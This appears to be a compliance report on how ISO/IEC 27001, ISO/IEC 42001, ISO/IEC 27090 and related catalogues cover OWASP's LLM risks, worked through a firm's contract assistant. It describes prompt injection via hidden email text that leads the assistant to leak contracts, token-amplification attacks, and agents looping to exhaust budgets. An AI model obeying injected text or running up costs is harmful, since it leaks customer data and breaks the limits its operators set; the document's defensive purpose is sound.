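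tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026) describes research in which manipulated chains of tool calls used over 60,000 tokens per query and cost up to 658 times the normal amount on some models. The final answers were still correct, so a user would have had no reason to complain. The multiplier depends on how cheap the normal query was, so it isn't a forecast for other applications. The attacks also slowed the service for others, cutting the performance of legitimate traffic by roughly half.

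The large bills that tianpan.co cites came from misused credentials instead. An API key for Google's Gemini models leaked in March 2026 and led to an $82,000 bill in 48 hours, and customers of Amazon's Bedrock service reported one-day spikes above $46,000. Managing keys properly under A.5.17 addresses this misuse but not the expensive email, whose sender needs no key.

Runaway consumption may not involve an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget by itself.

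### Whether Annex A has a control for rate limiting

OWASP says that ISO 27002 "has no control for" rate limiting. It says the same about limiting the resources a single input can use, except that the standard does cover monitoring. A.8.6, on capacity management, is arguably relevant because it requires the organisation to monitor its use of resources and adjust it to current and expected needs. A.8.14 requires enough redundancy to meet the organisation's availability requirements.

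Suppose the firm complies with A.8.6 by tracking its monthly token use and buying a larger quota whenever demand rises. The assistant never slows down, but each expensive email still costs $10.05, and the larger quota lets an attacker run up a larger bill. Similarly, if the firm adds a second supplier for redundancy under A.8.14 and switches to it when the first cuts off service, the attacker can run up charges on two accounts. A.8.14 is useful when a supplier has an outage, but its mapping to runaway cost is weak.

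A token budget for each customer is arguably a legitimate way to carry out A.8.6, because a firm can adjust its use of resources by reducing demand as well as by adding supply. An auditor would have little reason to object to seeing it listed under that control.

OWASP is right that no control requires a rate limit, but the firm can set one under A.8.6. That control maps partially to unbounded consumption if the firm's capacity rules limit tokens, steps and spending. Without those limits, the mapping is forced.

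A.8.6 also doesn't serve OWASP's main purpose in recommending rate limits, which is to slow attackers who learn by trial and error. At one attempt a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts would take about seven days, which gives the firm time to notice. Those attempts might never strain the firm's capacity. The same applies to cloning a model from its answers, although a firm that rents its model has less to lose than the supplier.

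OWASP's claim that ISO/IEC 27002 has no control for rejecting oversized input is harder to accept. Ordinary code can reliably check an email's length, and input validation is a standard part of secure coding under A.8.28. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an attacker submits an unusually large text that uses up memory and may crash the application. A.8.28 maps clearly to that attack if the code rejects the text before processing it, but it does not stop a short email that starts 60 calls.

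#### Setting the limits

Invicti reports that limiting the number of requests is no longer sufficient under the 2026 entry, which calls for spending caps, controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers that halt an agent. Cohen adds timeouts and limits on agent steps and tool calls. A budget of 30,000 tokens per email would give the contract assistant twice what an ordinary email needs and cap the input-token cost of 480 emails at $72.

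A cap on total spending is less safe by itself, because an attacker can use it to shut the assistant down for every customer. If the firm stops the assistant after $500 a day, 50 expensive emails could be enough. The firm should also set a budget for each sender that runs out well before the total does, though an attacker can write from several addresses.

The distinction also matters in the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2, because a large bill for a service that keeps running is not a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The firm can record the outage as an information security risk and list the cost as a consequence of the same attack.

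### Whether a wrong answer is an information security matter

Misinformation (LLM07:2026) is output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported, but credible enough to influence a person, a program or another agent. It ranked far higher in the incident record than in the practitioners' vote, a gap that Invicti calls the widest in the list. The security company Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker.

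The incident data doesn't support that conclusion, because a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage they did. The ranking also depends on where the incidents came from, since a database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers and a database of software vulnerabilities will contain few. The data is still a good reason not to rate misinformation as unlikely just because practitioners worry about it less.

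Wrong answers also matter more when an agent acts on them. If each step of a task is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task will be entirely right only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

Suppose a contract expires on 30 June and the assistant tells the customer it expires on 31 July. Nobody attacked the firm, and the stored contract is unchanged.

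Misinformation can be treated as a security matter because it affects integrity. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary standard for this family, defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, with no mention of an attacker. Security teams already deal with accidents, such as a failed disk that corrupts a database. OWASP lists "intended model behaviour" among the AI assets a security programme should protect. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* gives advice on both wrong answers and manipulated ones.

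One argument against counting the assistant's sentence as a breach of integrity is that the word "loss" doesn't fit, because the sentence was never accurate. Another is that the firm should arguably then count it as a breach when an employee misreads a contract over the phone, and the ISMS would have to cover every mistake anyone makes at work. Security staff also have no special skill in interpreting contracts, and OWASP calls unwanted model behaviour "a shared responsibility, beyond just security".

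The argument about loss is persuasive only if the assistant does no more than give an answer. If it enters the wrong date, 31 July, in the firm's contract register, it makes an accurate register inaccurate. That is a loss of integrity on any reading, just as it would be if an employee had mistyped the date. A wrong answer is also clearly a security matter if the firm relies on the model for a security decision, such as whether someone may open a file.

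The email to the customer is less clear-cut. The firm could reasonably leave it to the contracts department's quality process, if there is one and it covers the assistant. Otherwise, the firm should add the risk to the ISMS register, which takes a few minutes and at least gives the risk an owner. Arguing about scope instead may leave nobody responsible.

Once the risk is in the register, Annex A has few controls that treat it. Access controls, encryption and backups do not prevent the assistant from giving a wrong date. The firm could use A.5.10, on acceptable use, to require staff to open the original contract before relying on an answer. That mapping is partial because it depends on staff following the rule and does not cover replies that the assistant sends by itself.

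The useful measures must therefore come from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before the model acts. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises linking answers to their sources, having a person review advice to customers, and avoiding systems in which a model's response automatically triggers an email or payment. The staged commit meets the last two recommendations if the reviewer checks the facts as well as the attachments.

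For dates and prices, the firm can go further and have ordinary code copy the value from the contract register into the reply, so the model never writes it. Copying won't help when a customer asks whether a clause lets them end the contract early, so someone who understands the contract has to answer that question.

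## Do the newer AI standards fill the gaps?

The newer standards fill some of the gaps. ISO and IEC now publish both guidance that covers prompt injection and data poisoning by name and a certifiable standard with controls on data quality and human oversight. Neither has a specific remedy for an assistant that misreads an expiry date, and neither changes Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. To use their measures, a certified firm has to add them to its own system, which clause 6.1.3 allows.

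### ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on attacks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090:2026, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It is meant to help organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI, and detect and mitigate them throughout a system's life (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, so it applies to the firm with the contract assistant even though that firm rents its model.

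ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data and model poisoning, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection, according to the page about it on ISO27001security, an independent site about the ISO 27000 family. The standard has about a page of advice on each attack, explaining how it works, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the assets they affect and the life cycle stages at which they occur. A firm can use the annex in its risk assessment by looking up the attacks that affect each asset it owns.

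A risk owner can learn from a page that a countermeasure exists, but a developer needs more detail to build one. The OWASP AI Exchange is much longer, at over 300 pages. Its *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to the development of ISO/IEC 27090, so a firm that already uses the Exchange will probably recognise much of the standard's advice. For the same reason, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

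A certified firm would most like the standard to link each attack to the ISO/IEC 27002 controls that reduce it. One clause covers applying information security to AI, and according to ISO's abstract, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. But the four main sources that ISO27001security lists for the standard cover AI concepts, the AI life cycle, AI management and AI governance. ISO/IEC 27002 is not among the four, though the standard's bibliography is long. The firm should therefore check its own copy for such links, and plan to test each countermeasure against its own attack routes.

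ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, like ISO/IEC 27002, so nobody can hold a certificate for it. If a model supplier advertises "ISO/IEC 27090 certification", the firm should ask who assessed what, and against which requirements.

The standard's main limit is its focus on deliberate attacks. ISO27001security criticises it for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. The standard should therefore help with the hidden line in the customer's email, but much less with an agent that gets stuck in a loop and runs up a bill, or with a wrong date that nobody planted. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written before the standard was published, notes that the project began in 2022 and that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare. It acknowledges that standardising anything in such a fast-moving field is extremely difficult.

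### ISO/IEC 42001: a management system for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. As with ISO/IEC 27001, an outside body can certify an organisation against it. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for LLM applications, says both standards follow the template ISO uses for all its management system standards. A firm can therefore run both with one internal audit programme and one management review. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin.

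ISO/IEC 42001 has its own Annex A, with controls on AI policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with third parties. Its control numbers are easy to confuse with those in ISO/IEC 27001. For example, A.7.4 is about data quality in ISO/IEC 42001 but about monitoring premises for intruders in ISO/IEC 27001. A firm that uses both should put the standard's number in front of every control, as the headings of the first two columns in this table do.

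| Gap left by ISO/IEC 27001 | Relevant ISO/IEC 42001 controls | What the firm still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A false contract that an employee files in good faith | Data quality (A.7.4) and data provenance (A.7.5) | Who compares each contract with the signed original |
| No rule on when a person must approve an action | Use of AI systems (A.9), with guidance on human oversight | Which emails need approval, and how the software enforces it |
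| Wrong answers that nobody planted | Impact assessment (A.5), verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | How many wrong dates it can tolerate, and how to catch them |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Which attacks to look for, and how to limit the damage |

The standard addresses data quality and human oversight more directly than misinformation. When the assistant gives a customer the wrong expiry date, the stored contract is still accurate, so the data quality control can't correct the error. The firm has to consider who such an error would harm as part of the impact assessment, and A.6.2.4 requires it to test the system against criteria that it sets. For example, the firm could require the assistant to report at least 998 of 1,000 test dates correctly. That would be a real improvement on having no criterion, but the standard doesn't specify the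 number, and the test won't detect a wrong date in a live email.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers attacks only in abstract terms. In *使用による脅威*, an older Japanese translation of the OWASP AI Exchange's material on threats through use, OWASP judges that the standard's guidance on monitoring fully covers the Exchange's corresponding control, "but on a high abstraction level". OWASP also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not go into how to train models, trace the origin of data or keep validating a system after release, and recommends ISO/IEC 5338, on the AI life cycle, for those engineering questions.

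*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models that customers rent, reaches a similar judgement. It compares seven groups of frameworks and regulations against a set of security goals, and concludes that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 address all but one of the goals only at the level of the management system. It also finds that no framework in the comparison requires a supplier to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used, even though some suppliers' services deviate from the model they advertise. Even if the firm selects a fixed model version for the contract assistant, it has to trust the supplier to run that version.

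### From OWASP to Annex A by way of the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a more detailed catalogue, the *AI Controls Matrix*. The 2025 version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, with mappings to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, among others. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives the current total as 247. Thirteen of these are in the model security domain, which covers threats such as poisoning, prompt injection and theft of a model's parameters.

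The Alliance also writes guidance for each role in the supply chain, including model providers, application providers and customers. The firm with the contract assistant is both a customer of the model's supplier and, because it built the application, an application provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to obtain a provider's audit report, look for gaps that affect their own use, and track whether the provider fixes the critical findings. These steps are a practical way to carry out A.5.22, ISO/IEC 27001's control on monitoring suppliers.

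The matrix offers an indirect route from the OWASP list to ISO/IEC 27001. The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links its ten risks to the matrix, and the matrix has links to the ISO standards. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* describes a 2025 draft that compared the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", and rated each alignment as full, partial or absent. For version 1.1, Bregkou reports these results against ISO/IEC 42001:

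| Result | Control objectives | Share of 247 |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 145 | 59% |
| Partial gap | 97 | 39% |
| Full gap | 5 | 2% |

The figures probably include ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, as the draft did. The matrix contains controls on data centres and other infrastructure that ISO/IEC 42001 does not address, so that standard alone would probably leave more than five full gaps. A firm with only one of the two certificates should not treat 59% as its own coverage.

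#### What two hops can lose

Bregkou identifies AIS-15 as the matrix's control for prompt injection, so linking LLM01:2026 to AIS-15 is sensible. But if a second table linked AIS-15 to A.8.28, secure coding, as a partial match, someone who joined the tables and deleted the middle column would get a row that reads "prompt injection: secure coding".

Suppose a control such as AIS-15 asks developers to remove invisible text from outside documents and to keep the assistant from acting on instructions in the text that remains. Secure coding (A.8.28) overlaps with the first task. But if the customer writes an instruction in visible text, only the second task would help, and the firm can meet A.8.28 in full without attempting it. Linking prompt injection to AIS-15 is reasonable, and so is linking AIS-15 to A.8.28, but the combined row from prompt injection to A.8.28 is still forced when the instruction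 is visible.

The reason is that overlap does not carry over from one pair to the next. The set {1, 2} overlaps with {2, 3}, and {2, 3} overlaps with {3, 4}, but {1, 2} and {3, 4} have nothing in common. The set relations in NIST IR 8477 show when a second hop is safe:

| Relation of the matrix control to the ISO control | What a firm gains from meeting the ISO control |
|---|---|
| Equal | The whole matrix control |
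| Subset of | The whole matrix control, and more |
| Superset of | Part of the matrix control |
| Intersects with | The shared part, which may have no bearing on the risk |
| No relationship | Nothing |

Only the first two rows preserve whatever protection the matrix control gave. Each of the 97 partial gaps needs to be reassessed against a specific attack route. A "no gap" rating also needs checking, because a high-level requirement to manage AI risks can appear to cover a detailed control without obliging anyone to carry it out.

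Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) offers a similar bridge to ISO/IEC 42001. It gives the set relation for each item, which makes this check easier. OWASP's GenAI crosswalk avoids the middle step, but its individual links still need testing.

The matrix is more useful as a source of controls. The firm can adopt AIS-15 in full instead of looking for a weaker equivalent in Annex A. Bregkou also describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that relies on ISO/IEC 27001 and similar schemes for general IT security. The version of AIUC-1 for the second quarter of 2026 had no counterpart to AIS-15, so even with a certificate specific to agents, the firm may still have to treat prompt injection itself.

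### Drafts and revisions

Two more standards are on the way. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are preparing a cybersecurity standard to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. They sent the draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. It is for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which the contract assistant probably isn't, though other organisations can apply it. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, misleading inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

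The draft has a separate clause on threats to generative AI, including LLMs, but according to the contents list it runs to only about a page, compared with eleven for the other attacks. The draft's testing requirements may be more useful to a firm worried about prompt injection. They include stating what the attacker is assumed to know and setting acceptance criteria. Together, these make a test much harder to pass by running a list of old injections.

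The timetable could still change. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI Act standards. It allows a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and the drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements it covers. Following the current draft does not yet give a provider that presumption.

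ISO/IEC 27091 will give guidance on privacy in AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) registered its final draft for approval on 13 July 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, based on the December 2025 draft, lists threats including membership inference, model inversion and training data extraction, and remedies including data minimisation. The standard should therefore help with the minimisation gap in Annex A, but only for personal data.

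A firm should not wait for a new Annex A. JIPDEC (2025), a Japanese organisation that reports on the committee responsible for the ISO/IEC 27000 family, lists ISO/IEC 27001 as published with one amendment and shows no revision in progress. However, ISO and IEC registered a preliminary project to revise ISO/IEC 27002 on 11 June 2026, at stage 00.00, the first in their numbering (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO27001security also describes the work as in its early stages. If the revision takes the usual three years or more, new controls are unlikely before the middle of 2029, and ISO and IEC would then have to update Annex A to match.

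### Extend the ISMS or turn to something else?

People disagree about how much a general security framework can do for AI security. The AI Exchange advises organisations to keep their existing ISMS and add AI assets, threats and controls to it. AI systems are IT systems, so the ISO/IEC 27000 processes already apply. The ISMS also has risk owners, a budget, internal audits and top management's attention, which a new AI programme would have to secure from scratch.

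Separation also has drawbacks. If the contract assistant has its own risk register, the head of contracts may accept a risk in one register that the security team has rejected in the other. For software development, OWASP recommends mixing data scientists with software engineers and sees no need for a separate secure development framework for AI. It suggests starting by listing the AI systems in use or proposed, analysing their risks, and deciding who is responsible for each.

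OWASP notes that new laws such as the EU AI Act tend to specify outcomes, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 focuses on controls. An organisation should therefore add to its ISMS not only more controls but also ways to show that it has reduced a risk sufficiently.

The opposing view is that general frameworks provide too little oversight of LLM risks for this to be safe. Technology-neutral requirements leave each organisation to supply the specifics, and those that most need help are least able to do so. A firm that has never heard of prompt injection can assess its risks conscientiously, miss it, pass its audit and take the certificate as reassurance. On this view, advising the firm to add AI threats to its ISMS assumes it already has the knowledge a good framework would provide.

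#### The 2024 comparison of four frameworks

*From COBIT to ISO 42001* (McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to test that view. It compares ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and COBIT 2019, an IT governance framework. It divides each framework's provisions into seven areas, such as incident response and staff training, and gives each area a pass or fail for its handling of LLM risks.

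The researchers made the first assessment, then gave their findings and the frameworks to ChatGPT-4 and Claude. They repeated the analysis whenever either model's output contradicted the findings. Finally, two human experts reviewed the result.

| Area | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Process automation | Fail | Fail |
| Real-time analysis | Fail | Fail |
| Data security and protection | Fail | Pass |
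| Continuous monitoring and auditing | Fail | Pass |
| Incident response | Fail | Pass |
| Security awareness and training | Pass | Pass |
| Policy and compliance checks | Pass | Fail |
| Total | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The other two frameworks also passed two areas each. None of the four had adequate provisions against hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce plausible but false content. McIntosh and colleagues warned organisations that relying on any of them could create a false sense of security. By their figures, a firm that used both ISO standards would pass five areas but still fail process automation, the area in which they included misleading content.

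The scores are weaker evidence than they look. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that two experts may be too few to generalise from. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides partial coverage, which is what most Annex A controls offer for LLM risks. Because the analysis was repeated until both models agreed, their agreement is not independent support for the conclusions.

The control numbers are a more serious problem. McIntosh and colleagues support their verdict on ISO/IEC 27001:2022 with controls such as A.12.4.1, A.16.1 and A.18.1, which use the 2013 edition's numbering. The 2022 Annex A stops at A.8. They also cite A.7.2 for security awareness, but in the 2022 edition that control covers physical entry. A reader can't tell whether they assessed the old controls or the new ones under the wrong numbers.

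They also asked a different question from the one a customer asks about the contract assistant. They mainly studied the use of LLMs in security and compliance work, and their scoring scheme includes risks such as biased answers, data leaks and misclassified incidents, but not prompt injection or data poisoning. The study records one team's view of four frameworks in 2024, before ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Controls Matrix existed, so its totals are weak evidence of how today's Annex A handles the OWASP list.

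The finding on hallucination has held up better, since neither Annex A nor ISO/IEC 27090 offers much against wrong answers that no attacker caused. The general objection also survives the study's flaws, because ISO/IEC 27001 leaves each organisation to identify its own threats. That supports giving the ISMS better material, some of which the AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the matrix each supply, but it does little to justify running a second system beside it. McIntosh and colleagues themselves cite earlier researchers who found little evidence that security frameworks improve outcomes, and a firm has no better evidence that adding another would.

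The firm with the contract assistant is better off extending its ISMS, because it has one application, a rented model and an existing risk process. ISO/IEC 42001 becomes more attractive for an organisation that trains models, sells AI products to customers who ask for the certificate, or uses AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Unfair treatment of job applicants can be a serious harm even when no information has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, so an ISMS is poorly suited to managing it.

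### How an outside control enters the ISMS

Clause 6.1.3 allows controls from any source, so the firm can use an ISO/IEC 42001 control, an objective from the AI Controls Matrix or a paragraph from the AI Exchange. It doesn't need a second certificate or permission from its certification body, but it has to follow the same steps as for any other control.

Suppose the firm wants to adopt human oversight from ISO/IEC 42001. It has to rewrite the broad idea as something its staff can do, such as the staged commit described earlier:

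> An employee reviews and sends every email in which the assistant states contract terms or attaches a file. The assistant's account cannot send these emails.

When the firm then compares its controls with Annex A, it might find that it needs A.8.2 to deny the assistant permission to send. The firm lists the new control in the Statement of Applicability beside the Annex A controls, and the risk owner accepts the remaining risk, such as an employee pressing "send" without reading.

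Guidance uses the word "should", but once a firm declares a measure necessary, it has to carry it out, and an auditor can report a nonconformity if it doesn't. The wording therefore needs care. If the firm had written "the assistant resists all prompt injection", one successful attack would prove that the control had failed. The firm can keep to a rule about who sends which emails.

Adopting one control from a framework does not make the firm compliant with that framework, so the firm should not tell customers that it "follows ISO/IEC 42001". It should also paraphrase ISO's copyrighted text rather than copy it. The OWASP AI Exchange has waived copyright in its material, so the firm can copy whole paragraphs into its own control descriptions without asking or giving credit.

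The firm can also be selective, because it only has to justify leaving out controls that are in Annex A. If it adopts AIS-15 from the AI Controls Matrix, it does not have to justify leaving out the other 246 controls.

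## Which documents would an auditor expect?

A certified firm already has the documents an auditor will ask for: a scope, an inventory, a risk assessment, a treatment plan, a Statement of Applicability, and records of internal audits and management reviews. The auditor should be able to pick one risk, such as the hidden line in a customer's email, and follow it through all of them. The auditor can easily lose track of the risk when the LLM application is new, because one document may omit the application and another may cover it only with a phrase like "prompt injection".

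### What the auditor checks against

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and comparing it with audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, and a nonconformity is a failure to meet one. An auditor who thinks a control is weak can report a nonconformity only if they can name the requirement the firm has not met.

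The criteria for a certification audit are the requirements of the standard and the processes and documentation that the client has developed for itself, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), the International Accreditation Service's summary of the general certification rules. Every certified firm must therefore meet clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment. If a firm also writes in its own policy that it reviews every account's access rights each quarter, the auditor can hold it to that just as strictly.

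Annex A is not a list of criteria in this sense. The Hong Kong Accreditation Service assesses certification bodies using its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), which requires a certificate to state that the control set applied in the Statement of Applicability is "not used for conformity assessment". The checklist also notes that an organisation could earn a certificate even if none of its necessary controls came from Annex A. An auditor therefore can't report a nonconformity just because a firm lacks web filtering (A.8.23), but can if the firm listed the control as necessary and in place, or left it out without a justification.

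The OWASP list is not a criterion either, unless the firm adopts it in its own policy, a customer writes it into a contract, or a law or regulator requires it. For contracts and laws, IAS explains that the auditor examines whether the management system enables the firm to meet its obligations, but the audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditor would check that the firm has identified the contract clause and made someone responsible for it, but would not rule on whether the firm had broken the contract.

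A firm that adopts the list should make a commitment that an auditor can check, such as "We assess each LLM application against the current edition within 90 days of its publication." OWASP dates the 2026 edition 3 August, so under that rule the assessment of the contract assistant was due by 1 November. "We comply with the OWASP Top 10" is hard to audit, because a firm can't comply with a list of risks.

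### The two audit stages

Three documents cover how auditors work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for certifying any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024) adds requirements specific to information security, on matters such as auditors' competence, audit time and the wording of certificates. ISO 19011 gives guidance, mainly for internal audits and for organisations auditing their suppliers.

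A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the documents, confirms the scope, and checks that the firm is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. The auditor also points out concerns that could become nonconformities. In stage 2, the auditor visits the firm, interviews staff, watches them work and reads records to see whether the system is operating and effective. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

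The firm with the contract assistant has already been through both stages, so an outside auditor's first chance to examine the assistant will probably be an annual surveillance audit, and the auditor may not choose it. Suppose the ISMS covers 200 systems and the auditor picks ten at random in each of three annual audits. The chance of examining the assistant at least once would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

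ISO 19011 advises auditors to focus on what is significant, so they don't choose what to examine at random. They are therefore more likely to examine the assistant if its score in the risk register is realistic. An unrealistically low score could keep it out of both the audit sample and the treatment plan.

Practitioners differ on how closely certification auditors examine controls. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27006-1* says auditors have "only a passing interest" in the risks and controls themselves, enough to confirm that the management system is running. Watkins (2024), who co-edited the standard, says in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that auditors consider the effectiveness of controls across the whole certification cycle. Watkins also says that the standard's Annex E has a table of ways to review each Annex A control, including system testing for some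 of them.

Neither source gives figures on what auditors do in practice, so a firm should not rely on a certification audit to find out whether its assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. Annex E covers only the Annex A controls. If the firm adds its own control, the auditor has no ready-made guidance on how to review it, so the firm should describe the control precisely enough that the auditor can tell what evidence to look for.

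HKAS's checklist requires the members of an audit team to collectively know the current technology where information security may be an issue. Before the audit, the firm can tell its certification body about the assistant and ask who on the team understands LLM applications. If nobody does, the team can bring in a technical expert.

The certification body also has to ask in advance whether the firm will withhold any records as confidential. The firm may be reluctant to show its system prompt or its model supplier's audit report. If it withholds any records, the certification body must decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them.

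### Following the assistant through the documents

#### From scope to risk assessment

The audit trail starts with the scope set under clause 4.3. Suppose the firm's scope is "the management of customer contracts and correspondence". The assistant is in scope because it reads customers' emails and contracts, even though the scope doesn't mention AI. The model's supplier is outside the scope, but the firm depends on it. HKAS's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)*, in the version for the 2015 edition of the certification rules, includes a check that the client's risk assessment covers such interfaces with outside parties. ISO has replaced that edition, but Watkins reports that the requirements on conducting audits are largely unchanged.

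An auditor would next expect the asset inventory, with separate entries for the model, the system prompt, the contract store and the other parts described earlier. The auditor can check an entry by asking to see the asset, but that won't reveal assets that nobody entered. To find those, the auditor can compare the inventory with other records, such as the firm's software invoices. If a model supplier bills the firm every month but isn't in the inventory, the auditor has good reason to ask further questions.

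The risk assessment should have a date, a method and a named owner for each risk. Under clause 8.2, the auditor can compare the date of the assessment with the date the assistant went live. If the assistant went live in March and the firm first assessed it in October, the assistant answered customers' emails for seven months without a risk assessment.

#### Four risks, one of them recorded twice

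The firm scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get the risk level. A risk owner may accept a level of 8 or lower. The first two rows below show the same entry before and after repair. The firm marks its own controls with "AI".

| Risk as stated | Likelihood × impact | Annex A controls relied on | Controls added from elsewhere | Residual risk and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
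| Done badly: "Prompt injection" | 2 × 3 = 6 | A.8.7, implemented | None | "Low"; IT manager |
| Repaired: text in an incoming email makes the assistant send one customer's contracts to another | 4 × 5 = 20 | A.8.3 limits searches to the sender's contracts; A.8.2 withholds the right to send terms or attachments | AI-1: an employee reviews and sends every reply with terms or attachments | 2 × 3 = 6, for a misleading reply that an employee approves; head of contracts |
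| Someone files a false contract, and the assistant quotes its terms | 3 × 4 = 12 | A.5.12 labels contracts by integrity; A.5.3 separates filing from checking | AI-2: someone compares each contract with the signed original before the assistant may use it | 2 × 4 = 8, for a careless check; head of contracts |
| A trainee's question brings up a director's employment contract | 4 × 4 = 16 | A.8.3 applies the file server's permissions to every search | None | 2 × 4 = 8, for a folder with the wrong permissions; head of personnel |
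| One sender's emails use up the day's budget, and the assistant stops for everyone | 3 × 3 = 9 | A.8.6, with a token budget for each email and each sender | None | 2 × 3 = 6, for an attacker with several addresses; head of IT |

The bad row is hard to spot because "A.8.7, implemented" is true. The firm runs up-to-date antivirus software and trains its staff. But the row describes no event or consequence, so the score of 6 is a guess that isn't tied to a specific risk. Because 6 is below the firm's limit, nobody had to look for further controls. The owner is also an IT manager who has no authority to decide how much risk to take with customers' contracts.

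The repair starts with the first cell. Once it describes an email that causes a leak of contracts, the impact is clearly higher than 3, antivirus software clearly wouldn't stop the leak, and the head of contracts is the obvious owner. The repaired row still ends at 6, but the head of contracts can now explain that number by pointing to the limited searches and the employee who reads each reply, both of which the auditor can check.

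#### The Statement of Applicability

Unlike the risk register, the Statement of Applicability is organised by control, and one control can treat several of the risks above. An extract from the firm's could look like this:

| Control | Needed | Reason | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.8.3 Access restriction | Yes | Limits the assistant to the sender's contracts, and employees to folders they may read | Yes |
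| A.8.7 Malware protection | Yes | Protects computers and the mail server from malicious programs; the firm does not rely on it against hidden instructions | Yes |
| A.8.30 Outsourced development | No | The firm hires no outside developers | Not applicable |
| AI-1 Approval of replies | Yes | Treats injected instructions; adapted from the OWASP AI Exchange | Yes |
| AI-2 Contract review | Yes | Treats false contracts in the store | Not yet; new contracts only, older ones by 31 March 2027 |

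The standard doesn't require the remark about what A.8.7 is not for, but the remark helps readers avoid the mistake in the bad row. "Not yet" is an acceptable entry because the statement has to record whether each control is in place, and a false "yes" would be a much bigger problem. For a control marked "not yet", the auditor will look for the deadline and the person responsible in the treatment plan.

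A firm that borrows a control from another standard has more work to do if it wants its certificate to name that standard as a source of controls. Under HKAS's checklist, the firm must have compared all its necessary controls with those in the other standard and justified omitting any of them. Watkins adds that the certificate must not imply that the firm conforms to that standard.

#### Acceptance, internal audit and management review

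An owner who accepts a residual risk under clause 6.1.3 should know what it is. The ISO definition of risk treatment includes "retaining the risk by informed choice". A signature under "prompt injection: low" would be poor evidence of an informed choice, because the owner could have signed without learning that a stranger's email might influence the LLM's reply. A better record states what could still happen, when the owner accepted the risk and when they will review it.

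Clause 9.2 requires internal audits. ISO advises that internal auditors be independent of the work they audit where practicable, but acknowledges that small organisations may not achieve full independence. The developer who built the assistant should not be the only person who audits it. The certification body can't do the internal audit, because it has to remain independent of that audit.

Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the management system, including changes, audit results and progress on treating risks. Minutes that record a decision, such as keeping AI-1 in place until the next review, are stronger evidence than minutes that read "AI risks discussed", because an auditor can check whether anyone acted on the decision.

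### Keeping the trail in one record

An auditor with only a few hours may not be able to assemble all this from seven documents. OWASP suggests a compliance record that links a requirement to its applicability, the risk, the control, the control owner, the evidence and the review status. OWASP designed the chain for legal, contractual and internal requirements, but it also suits an ISMS. For the hidden line, the firm's record might read:

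| Link | Entry for the contract assistant |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A customer's contract forbids the firm to disclose its terms to others |
| Applicability | The clause applies because the assistant can read that contract |
| Risk | Text in another customer's email makes the assistant send the terms |
| Control | AI-1, supported by A.8.2 and A.8.3 |
| Control owner | The mail system's administrator, who keeps the assistant from sending these replies |
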